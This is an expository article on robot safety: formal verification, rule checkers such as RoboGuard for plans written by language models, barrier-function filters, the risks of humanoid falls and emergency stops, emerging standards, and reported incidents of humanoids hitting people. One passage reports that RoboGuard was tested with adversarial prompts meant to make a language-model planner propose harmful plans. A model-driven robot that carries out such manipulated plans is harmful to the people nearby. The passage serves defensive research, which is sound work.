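Salehi Fathabadi (2025) argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that the assurances formal methods produce do not lead people to trust robots, while research on trust lacks the rigour that dangerous machines need. Railway operators, for example, can't read temporal logic formulas. If engineers prove that a train control system never causes a collision but the operators can't see why it acts as it does, the operators may override it by hand and make the railway less safe.

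The train example is hypothetical, and the paper's figures come from surveys about AI use, not about verified robots. In these surveys, 44% of people were comfortable with businesses using AI, and 91% of organisations doubted that they were ready to use it safely. The paper reports no experiment in which people distrusted a robot because they could not understand its proof. The claim that proofs fail to produce trust is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for overtrust.

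Salehi Fathabadi proposes to verify trust properties alongside safety, using a definition of roughly this form:

TrustWorthy(action, context, user) ≡ Explainable(action, user's expertise) ∧ Predictable(action, task) ∧ Safe(action, constraints)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that is safe but baffling to this user would fail the check. This requirement is useful for the train, and it lets a designer ask for different explanations for a surgeon and a patient.

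The difficulty is in how designers would define the terms. The paper calls for definitions based on robot behaviour that experiments have shown to correlate with trust. But in the evacuation studies, people trusted a robot with bright lights, an official-looking sign or a well-timed apology. A designer who formalised those findings could prove that people will trust a robot without proving that the robot is trustworthy. The "Safe" term would exclude some untrustworthy robots, provided that its constraints covered the fault in question. The paper raises both problems in different places, how to prove that a robot's behaviour justifies trust and how to prove that safety mechanisms build it.

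Whether people will trust a robot also depends on the people, so a proof can only assume it, and the assumption would be hard to transfer between settings. In Wagner's virtual study, 60% followed a shepherding robot that had made a mistake, while in the Georgia Tech corridor everyone did. Researchers can measure calibration directly by counting how often people follow the robot when its directions are right and when they are wrong. The dark-room trial was a very small test of the second case.

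The paper also calls for software that translates proofs into evidence ordinary people can understand. The translation would have to include the proofs' assumptions. The proof for the Munich arm limits how hard the arm can hit a person only if the arm has that person's position, so a label reading "mathematically proven safe" would mislead a visitor standing out of the cameras' view.

Formal methods could instead check the signals that people rely on. For an evacuation robot, a requirement might be

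G (pointing ⇒ route open)

which means that whenever the robot points somewhere, people can get out that way. A monitor could fold the arms and switch off the sign whenever the robot lost its position or could not confirm the route. This would have stopped the robot from pointing to the dark room, whatever the evacuee believed about it. Standing still with the arms raised would not be a fail-safe state for such a robot, because people may obey the arms or, like two of the Georgia Tech volunteers, simply wait beside it. Even the better requirement depends on the robot's information about the building. Wagner warns that if someone closes a corridor or an exit without updating the map, the robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists, and recommends testing the robots every year, like other emergency equipment.

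## A rule checker for robots directed by language models

The evacuees at Georgia Tech could not easily catch the robot's mistakes because they knew so little about the building. Software with a floor plan and a list of rules could catch some of those mistakes. It could also stop a robot from putting a metal bowl in the microwave, which KnowNo would allow if a person chose it, because a rule against metal in microwaves applies no matter who is asking.

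Many newer robots get their plans from a large language model or their movements from a vision-language-action model. Nobody can yet prove that such a network always obeys a rule, so researchers have begun to check its output instead. RoboGuard, a 2025 system, checks and repairs a language model's plan before the robot carries it out.

### Why nobody proves the network itself

Software that verifies a neural network tries to answer one question:

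∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

N is the network, P describes the inputs, and Q describes a forbidden output. The software uses the formula to check whether any input that P describes produces a forbidden output. If it shows that none does, the network is safe for all of those inputs. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that this problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of known methods grows extremely quickly with the size of the network. Existing tools can handle only fairly small networks.

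Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest between such tools. In one task, a tool might receive a network that recognises handwritten digits, an image, and a small limit on how much the image may change. The tool must prove that the network's answer stays the same within that limit, or find a changed image that alters it. It gains 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many tools handle only networks of shallow or moderate depth with simple internal functions, while the best robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, for which verification has barely begun.

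Even a much faster verifier could not prove that a network never drives an arm into a person unless somebody wrote a P that covers every camera image with a person near the arm. A formula can easily describe all the images that differ slightly from one photograph, but no known formula picks out the images that show a person. Zheng and colleagues make this point about raw sensor signals and the activity inside a network as well, none of which has a meaning that a specification can refer to.

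Q is just as hard to write when the requirement is "do not harm humans". A kitchen robot can harm someone by hitting them, by leaving a pan handle over the edge of the hob, or by serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy, and any formula would cover some of these and miss others.

### What engineers can prove about learned controllers

Manganaris and colleagues sort the available methods mainly by the requirements they can handle. More expressive methods generally require more of the model and scale less well to large systems.

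| Method | What it can establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | Almost any temporal-logic requirement | A faithful model with a limited number of states |
| Reachable sets | The robot reaches one region and avoids another | Usually an accurate model of how the robot moves |
| Certificate functions | The robot stays in a safe region, or settles where it should | A function with the right properties in every state |
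| Runtime monitoring | Nothing in advance, but it can detect failures during operation | Signals that reveal a failure |

The first two methods have mostly been used in small simulations. One early study verified a network that steered a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions, and most work on reachable sets has used quadrotors or simplified cars. Runtime monitors have worked on real one-armed and two-armed robots. Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to give up some certainty in return for methods that work on larger systems.

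Certificate functions are useful for robot arms, as a later example shows. A barrier function, which is one kind of certificate function, gives every state a number whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. If the number can never cross zero, a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. A neural network can learn a barrier function from examples, but the result may be wrong in states the examples missed, so other software has to check it.

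FEARL, built by Corsi and colleagues, avoids the size problem by splitting the controller into two networks. A large network processes images and language and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which chooses the action. The small network also receives readings from a simple sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. This network has two layers of 32 units and, in one version, roughly 2,000 weights, compared with hundreds of millions in the vision-language-action model that feeds it.

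A typical requirement for the small network would be "if the beam ahead reads less than 30 centimetres, never choose forward". The verifier searches for regions of the input space where the network meets this requirement for every list of numbers the large network could send, so a hallucination in the large network cannot cause a violation there. A shield monitors the remaining regions. Corsi and colleagues recorded no violations with the shield in any of their test environments, and moved the indoor controller to a real wheeled robot without retraining. The verifier relies partly on sampling, so a small share of the certified inputs may still be unsafe.

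The indoor robot had 11 beams across the half-circle in front of it. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 18 degrees apart, which leaves a 31-centimetre gap at one metre. A chair leg or a toddler's leg fits in that gap. The measured distances also don't show whether a door is a fire exit or a bowl is metal, so FEARL cannot enforce the rules that RoboGuard is for.

### One instruction, step by step

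Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard general safety rules in ordinary language and a description of the robot's abilities. During operation, RoboGuard also receives the robot's world model (here, a map with labelled places and objects) and the plan that the language model proposes. The example below is invented but follows RoboGuard's procedure.

Suppose a porter tells a delivery robot, "Take the trolley to the east door and wait there for the van." One of the robot's rules is "Do not block emergency exits." Its map shows a lobby, a corridor, a storeroom and an east door, which is marked as a fire exit. The language model that plans for the robot outputs a plan to go down the corridor to the door and wait there.

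A second language model, which RoboGuard's developers call the root of trust, reads the rules and the map. It first reasons in words: the east door is an emergency exit, and a robot standing there with a trolley would block it. Then it writes a constraint in temporal logic:

G ¬at(east door)

The formula means "the robot is never at the east door". It applies the general rule to one door in one building and refers only to things on the map. The second model works from the rules and the map, so a cleverly worded request may mislead the planner without misleading the checker.

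Ordinary software then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one step at a time and records whether the plan has broken the rule. The proposed plan breaks it at the second step. The software next searches for a plan that never breaks the rule and departs as little as possible from the original. The search is exact, and it is small here because there are only four places to consider.

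The formula above is stricter than the rule, since it stops the robot from ever leaving by the east door. The second model might therefore write something more permissive:

G (at(east door) ⇒ X ¬at(east door))

X means "at the next step", so the robot may pass through the doorway but may not stay there. The table shows the closest permitted plan in each case, assuming that the software measures closeness by the number of steps it has to change.

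| Step | Original plan | Repaired, never at the door | Repaired, never stays at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| 2 | East door | Corridor | East door |
| 3 | East door | Corridor | Corridor |
| 4 | East door | Corridor | East door |
| 5 | East door | Corridor | Corridor |

Under the second formula, the robot shuttles back and forth with its trolley and blocks the fire exit half the time without breaking the rule. A better version is G (at(east door) ⇒ X G ¬at(east door)), which lets the robot pass through once and never return. All three formulas are reasonable first attempts at "do not block emergency exits", and the plan-checking software cannot determine which one the building's fire officer would accept.

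The first repair is safe, but the porter may return to find the trolley in the wrong place. A robot built on the interaction-centred approach would say, "I can't wait at the east door because it's a fire exit. Shall I wait in the corridor?" The formula specifies both the place and the restriction, which makes that explanation easy to produce.

### Unsafe plans with and without the checker

RoboGuard's developers tested it in simulation and on a real robot, using prompts designed to make the planner propose something harmful. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without hurting performance on safe plans. It did significantly better when the second language model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas.

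The 92% is a worst case, because the developers chose prompts meant to defeat the planner. A porter with a trolley would run into trouble much less often. The fall to below 2.5% is more informative, as it shows that the second model usually identified the danger in the scene and wrote a constraint that ruled it out. Because the check on the plan is exact, an unsafe plan that passed most likely did so because a formula was missing or wrong.

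The result for safe plans matters almost as much, because a checker that rejected every plan would score zero on the first measure, like the robot that never moves. But the result covers only the rules and scenes in those trials, and a longer list of rules gives the second model more chances to forbid something harmless.

### An exact check on uncertain inputs

The trials mainly tested whether a hostile request could get past the checker. A wrong entry on the map is a different fault that can occur without a hostile person. With the porter's request, the check can succeed while the robot still blocks the exit.

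| What went wrong | Formula the software received | Verdict on waiting at the east door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | G ¬at(east door) | Rejected |
| The map calls the fire exit "door" | None about this door | Accepted |
| The second model puts "not" in the wrong place | ¬G at(east door) | Accepted, because the robot starts elsewhere |
| Nobody wrote a rule about exits | None | Accepted |

The software is correct in every row. The misplaced "not" is the mistake Tumova and colleagues made with the epoxy floor. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, concludes more generally that constraints of this kind can block unsafe actions, but that the guarantee holds only relative to the encoded constraint and the interface through which the software applies it.

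The exact part can do little to compensate for errors in the map or the formula. If, to use invented figures, the map labels 95% of fire exits correctly and the second model then writes a correct formula 98% of the time, the checker stops 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of the plans that would block an exit. A better search algorithm would not raise this percentage. The metal bowl is probably a harder case than the fire exit, because exits have signs, while a camera may not be able to tell brushed steel from grey ceramic.

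Zheng and colleagues want the world model to record uncertainty as well as facts. The map could then give the east door a 30% probability of being a fire exit, and the designer could apply the rule to any door above 5%. This would catch more unlabelled exits but cause more needless detours. Similarly, a drone with low confidence in its forecast keeps further away from people.

For the translation step, Manganaris and colleagues ask a language model for several translations of the same sentence and choose among them by vote. The software can check exactly whether two formulas mean the same thing, even if they look different. If each translation were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of five would be right 99% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because all five translations may misread an ambiguous word such as "block" in the same way.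 In that case the robot needs to ask someone, as KnowNo does, or an engineer has to read the formula before the robot uses it.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the instruction itself. Its system turns a request to a robot arm into signal temporal logic, enforces and monitors the formula while the arm moves, and replans when something goes wrong. On 49 combinations of task and constraint, the arm completed the task without breaking the constraint 80% of the time. On a real table-top, the system beat a similar one without formulas in all four categories of task, by up to 45 percentage points. A 20% failure rate is far too high for a rule about fire exits, but it includes tasks that the arm did not finish.

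### Guarding movements instead of plans

The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes action safety, which concerns physical limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. RoboGuard mostly handles decision safety. The instruction "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet" breaks no rule, but the arm may still knock over a carton of milk while moving the bowl.

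*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS that sits between a vision-language-action model and the robot arm and works without retraining the model. A second model takes the scene and the instruction and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. Other software finds that object in the camera image, uses depth measurements to locate it in space, and encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.

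The distance between the two ellipsoids, h, serves as the barrier function. Twenty times a second, the filter picks the movement closest to the one the model requested, subject to

dh/dt ≥ −10h

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, so the gripper may approach the obstacle at no more than ten times the remaining distance per second. At 10 centimetres the limit is 1 metre a second, and at 1 centimetre it is 10 centimetres a second. In one twentieth of a second the gripper can cover at most half of the remaining gap, and it never closes the gap. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, assuming the software has identified the right object and the ellipsoids enclose the object and the gripper.

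They tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated episodes in which everyday objects stood near the target or in the arm's path. The underlying model was π<sub>0.5</sub>, one of the networks described earlier that sometimes ignore their instructions. A collision did not end an episode, so the arm could hit something and still complete its task.

| Episodes | Method | No collision | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
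| Gripper moves without turning | π<sub>0.5</sub> alone | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Gripper moves without turning | With AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Gripper moves and turns | π<sub>0.5</sub> alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Gripper moves and turns | With AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Moves and turns, long tasks only | π<sub>0.5</sub> alone | 16.5% | 54.3% |
| Moves and turns, long tasks only | With AEGIS | 59.8% | 46.3% |

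The improvement is large, and on average the arm also completed more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked objects over its target. But the arm still collided with something in 22% to 31% of episodes. The theorem is sound, but its assumptions were false in a substantial share of the episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to the perception software, which sometimes misidentified an object, put it in the wrong place, or underestimated its size. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which could easily include the handle of a jug. The proof also covers only the gripper, so it doesn't rule out collisions with the arm's elbow.

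On long tasks with full movement, AEGIS lowered the completion rate by eight percentage points. The filter steers the gripper round obstacles, often higher than in the model's training data, and the model may then be unable to resume the task. Römer and colleagues saw the same problem when a filter steered the Munich arm away from people. A real-robot comparison of AEGIS is available only as a video, without counts of the outcomes.

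Designers can also build the constraint into training. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If it can, the robot's controller learns only to do the task better, and if it can't, the controller learns only to get back to safety. The method was compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises unsafe behaviour throughout training. Across five test environments, it reduced the total safety cost, a measure of how often and how badly the robot broke its limits, by an average of 57%, and raised the share of tasks completed by 13 percentage points.

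The finished controller runs without a filter, so nothing stops it if it has learned unsafe behaviour. Tayal and Nambi measure its safety but do not guarantee it. Their safety signal also starts from the judgement of a learned model, a vision-language model that scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. They calibrate these scores using one safe-or-unsafe label for each whole run.

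Training and filtering could work together, since the filter would push the arm into unfamiliar positions less often if the controller rarely headed for obstacles. The AEGIS tests used objects such as milk cartons, which stay still unless hit. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles and collisions involving the rest of the arm to later work.

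## Humanoid robots working near people

The shields for robot arms described earlier all rely on the arm being safe once it has stopped. A walking humanoid doesn't meet that condition. It is dynamically stable, meaning it stays up only while software keeps correcting its balance, so it falls if it loses power. Arms fixed to a bench and most wheeled robots are statically stable, meaning they stay up with their motors off. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026. A safety engineer quoted there warned that such a robot "can fall over and crush you".

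### The energy of a fall

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kilograms. If the centre of mass of such a robot is 0.9 metres above the floor, a complete fall releases at most

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 J

The ISO limit for a robot arm's blunt contact with a person's chest is 1.6 joules. The whole fall releases about 706 joules, or about 440 times that limit, though a bystander would rarely receive all of it, because the robot may hit them on the way down and its joints may fold. A rough estimate for a partial fall treats the robot as a stiff pole 1.8 metres tall that tips over about its feet. By the time it has tilted by an angle θ from vertical, it has released 706 × (1 − cos θ) joules.

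| Tilt | Distance its head has moved sideways | Energy released | Multiple of the chest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 0.13 m | 1.7 J | 1.1 |
| 10° | 0.31 m | 11 J | 7 |
| 30° | 0.90 m | 95 J | 59 |
| 90° | 1.80 m | 706 J | 441 |

The robot exceeds the energy limit after tilting only four degrees. Someone standing 0.9 metres away could be hit by a body carrying about 59 times the limit. The limit is based on pain, so exceeding it by that much would not necessarily be fatal. A person of the same weight falling onto someone would release as much energy, but people are softer than metal and usually try to break their fall.

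Slowing a humanoid doesn't protect people the way slowing the Munich arm does, because the energy of a fall comes from the robot's height, not its walking speed. The designer has to prevent the fall, direct it away from people or keep people out of range. The last option is easy to prove safe but needs a lot of space. If the fall takes about a second and reaches 1.8 metres, and people walk at up to 1.6 metres a second, nobody may be within 3.4 metres of the robot when it starts to fall.

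### When stopping needs power

The safety proof for the Munich shield works by induction. It assumes that the robot always has a verified way to stop and that it stays safe once stopped. A walking robot may not meet either condition. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the second problem the fail-passive gap. Safety standards assume that a machine is safe when switched off, which is true of ordinary machines, but a standing humanoid is safe only while its sensors, motors and balancing software all keep working.

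The first condition fails in the middle of a step. The robot can slow quickly with both feet down, but with one foot in the air it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly may knock it over. The time it needs to stop therefore depends on when in the step the command arrives.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, picked up and dropped one-inch cubes. When somebody crosses a light curtain on the open side, an industrial safety controller wirelessly commands the robot to stop and stand. Engineers know how to calculate the reliability of the curtain and the controller, but the stop also depends on the wireless message and Unitree's balancing software, and nobody has established a failure rate for them. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines,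 a pair of switches cuts the power instead, and the whole system has a dangerous failure about once in 136 million hours.

Even the classification of the stop is unsettled. Machine standards distinguish cutting the power at once (category 0), stopping under control and then cutting the power (category 1), and stopping under control with the power left on (category 2). An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but category 2 better suits a robot that needs power to stay standing.

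The robot takes between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total, from the curtain being triggered to the robot standing still, at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the width of the cell. The total appears to count only 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, but the system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. With the longer wait, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds to both figures.

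Ding and colleagues cut the robot's wireless link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging but compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The researchers do not claim that the complete system meets any certified level of safety.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

If some states have no safe stop, a monitor could at least detect them. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, give each state *x* of the robot a value:

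V(x) = P(safe U<sub>[0,T]</sub> standing | stop triggered in state x)

U means "until". The value is the probability that, after someone presses the stop button, the robot reaches a stable standing posture within T seconds and does not fall, hit anything or overstrain a joint before then. A state counts as stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold. The researchers simulated many stops and trained a neural network on the results to estimate the probability.

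The G1 humanoid had to take an object from a conveyor, carry it and put it down. In simulation, emergency stops triggered at moments sampled evenly throughout the task failed about 28% of the time. Most failures were collisions rather than falls. The stop routine moves both arms to a fixed posture regardless of the surroundings, so near the conveyor the arms hit things. They could presumably also hit a person who had just reached in.

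| Test of the monitor | Unstoppable states it recognised | Stoppable states it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal conditions | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, floor with more grip | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| States recorded on the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

Sun and colleagues trained the monitor differently for some of these tests, so small differences between rows mean little. But the floor matters a great deal. On a floor with more grip, the robot tips over its own feet when it brakes hard, and the monitor missed a quarter of the states in which stopping would fail. In the last row, the states came from a real robot but the stops were simulated, so the 94.1% does not show how often a real G1 would have stayed upright.

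Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of dangerous states satisfies level 2 on the industry reliability scale for safety functions. This is too generous, because the figure comes from simulation, depends on a threshold that raises a false alarm in 38% of harmless states, and leaves out computer and sensor failures. A later paper by Ding and colleagues, which shares three Siemens researchers with the first, concludes that a learned monitor does not by itself provide the evidence that certification requires.

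A humanoid robot that cannot stop upright may still be able to control how it falls. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds this ability to a simulated G1. One network learns to stop the robot from any movement, and others estimate whether the stop will succeed and switch to a controlled fall if it won't. The stop worked from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states unlike those in training. The FAITH filter described earlier also directs the fall away from a person, but neither system comes with a proof of where the robot will land.

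### Standards, cages and makers' remedies

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to the ISO proposal for such a standard, the existing standard for industrial arms leaves out the risks of moving about, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not cover industry. ISO approved the new project, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, had told a conference that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it in about May 2028. In June 2026, ISO's website listed the project as a committee draft, which committee members review before a wider vote.

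The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", regardless of how many legs or wheels they have. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and doesn't cover homes, restaurants or stages. It also excludes robots that an operator steers the whole time they travel. A second part will cover how companies install the robots.

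China is on a similar schedule. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed developing at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Until such standards exist, a barrier is the simplest protection. Mint reported that robots from the American company Agility Robotics were working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory in mid-2026. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to leave their cages by April 2028, just before the ISO standard is due.

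Neura's founder told the Journal that if the company's robot detects a fault such as a dead knee joint, it tries to recover its balance, and if that fails it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". This would shrink the area in which it can hit someone, but it wouldn't reduce the energy of the fall, and it needs enough working joints to fold the robot in the right direction.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and presented it as able to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When the robot detects a person, it moves out of the way, stops or sinks into a seated position, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Sitting is the most interesting of these responses for a proof because, if the seated robot stays put without power, it has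 a passive fail-safe state, like a braked arm. A designer could then try to rebuild the inductive proof used for arms by checking at every step that the robot can still sit down in time. This would be much harder than checking that an arm can brake, since it has to account for the feet, the floor and the balancing software as the robot sits down. The public evidence for Digit 5's behaviour is mainly a promotional video and the company's own description.

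An Nvidia chip on Digit 5 monitors for people nearby, and in the summer Nvidia also announced a safety system for humanoids that can halt the robot when its sensors indicate danger. Dedicated safety hardware addresses one weakness that Ding and colleagues found in the G1, whose onboard computer is not built to safety standards and could fail to act on a stop command. A robot with this hardware still depends on balancing, because other software and all the leg motors have to carry out the stop after the safety computer sends the command.

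Other companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, a Californian firm, mounts long arms on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom, and its co-founder says the robot "will not fall". The methods used for the Munich arm could then apply again, with adjustments for a moving base. But the robot can't handle stairs or rough ground, which are part of the reason for building a humanoid.

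### What happened in front of audiences

Makers told the Journal that they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. Several robots hit or nearly hit people in 2026, though, mostly at shows and in shops.

In March, a dancing robot at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked tableware and food about in front of diners, but nobody was hurt. Three employees pulled it away by a strap at its neck while it kept dancing. According to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, the company said that the robot had not malfunctioned, that it was performing preprogrammed movements, and that staff had moved it closer to a table at a guest's request. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* reports that one employee seemed to be searching for the controls in a phone app while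 holding on to the robot.

In the worst known case, a G1 in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. A video of the incident spread in June. The boy was not seriously injured, and his mother complained that staff reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. At another show in China, a G1 unexpectedly turned towards the front row with an arm out and hit a child in the face, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026).

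Two other robots became dangerous after falling. According to Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child*, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed on the ground and gave a man a bloody nose. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, a robot tripped but kept throwing kung-fu kicks near the other performers.

Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* reports that in September a robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. It also reports that a robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, advanced on a customer with kicking movements after he pushed it. The article does not establish whether the Saratov robot's programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator caused the response.

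Infobae attributes most documented incidents to software or calibration faults, but the reports cite no engineering investigation of any of them. Haidilao's account suggests a different cause, that the robot was running its intended program in an unsuitable place. A scripted dance does not change according to who is nearby, so a child can be within reach of a kick even when the robot and its software are working correctly.

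Most of these incidents call for fairly simple requirements. With illustrative limits, two of them might be

G (person within 2 m ⇒ ¬kicking)

G (fallen ⇒ F<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> motors off)

The first requirement would need reliable detection of people, or a barrier around the stage that stops the show when someone crosses it. The second is easier because cutting the robot's power is safe once it is lying flat and can't fall any further, so the only difficulty is detecting the fall. Neither formula depends on knowing what spectators want. The developer's lost remote suggests a third requirement, that a second person outside the robot's reach should always hold a stop control.

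The Saratov case is less simple. According to Infobae, the customer shook hands with the shop assistant, then offered his hand to the robot and shoved its shoulder when it didn't respond. He probably wouldn't have offered his hand to a wheeled box. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a slide deck by Prather, a standards specialist at ASTM International, lists untrained users, emotional influence and dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards do not address.

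### Social behaviour as a requirement

In its expert survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, the working group HRI4Humanoids sets out to develop standard terms and technical specifications for seven types of social behaviour: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, sound and timing. The survey gathers opinions and sets no limits on these behaviours, so the requirements in the table below are invented examples of what such a specification might contain.

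| Behaviour | What a monitor could check | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Stays 1.2 m away unless handing something over | Whether this person feels crowded |
| Touch | Contact stays below an energy limit and follows a spoken warning | Whether the touch was welcome |
| Gaze | Turns its head to an object at least half a second before reaching for it | Whether the person noticed, or felt stared at |
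| Pointing | Points within 5° of the object, with no other object within 15° | Whether the person picked out the right object |
| Body movement | Keeps its hands below 0.5 m/s within reach of anyone | Whether a gesture looks friendly or threatening |
| Sound | Speaks between 55 and 65 decibels | Whether the tone suits the occasion |
| Timing | Answers within two seconds | Whether it interrupted a thought |

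The middle column refers to distances, angles, speeds and delays, which a robot can measure and a temporal-logic formula can express. The right-hand column depends on what a person perceives or feels, which the robot can at best estimate from their behaviour. A proof about such an estimate would have the same weakness as BERT 2's check on whether the person was ready.

Even for measurable rules, no single number suits everyone. According to research summarised in *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), which describes a greeting robot, people keep different distances from robots than from one another, and both distance and greetings vary with culture. *SensHRPS* (2025), which looks for signs of discomfort in people's eye movements near a tall humanoid, notes that earlier findings on how distance affects an interaction are inconsistent. A standard could therefore set a minimum distance for safety and require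 the robot to let people or operators choose a larger one. A monitor can check that the robot keeps to the chosen distance.

Some of the items in the right-hand column can be tested, though not proved. A standard might require that at least 90 of 100 untrained people, shown a robot's gesture, can say what it is about to do. Manufacturers could run such a test before sale, but would have to repeat it for other countries and for children. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) proposes recording speech, gaze, gesture, distance, turn-taking and the outcome of each interaction in a common format, which would make results from different robots easier to compare. Researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure. The *Humanoids 2025 Workshop* (2025), a meeting on standards in Seoul, listed how to measure stability and the quality of interaction among the open questions.

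Digit 5 sits down when people come too close, and this behaviour shows why the two kinds of requirement need testing together. Agility designed it as a safety measure, and an engineer would judge it by how quickly and reliably the robot gets down. Tangermann saw a robot that "cowers in apparent fear" and found this oddly reassuring. Someone else might think the robot had broken down and walk over to help, which would bring them within its reach.
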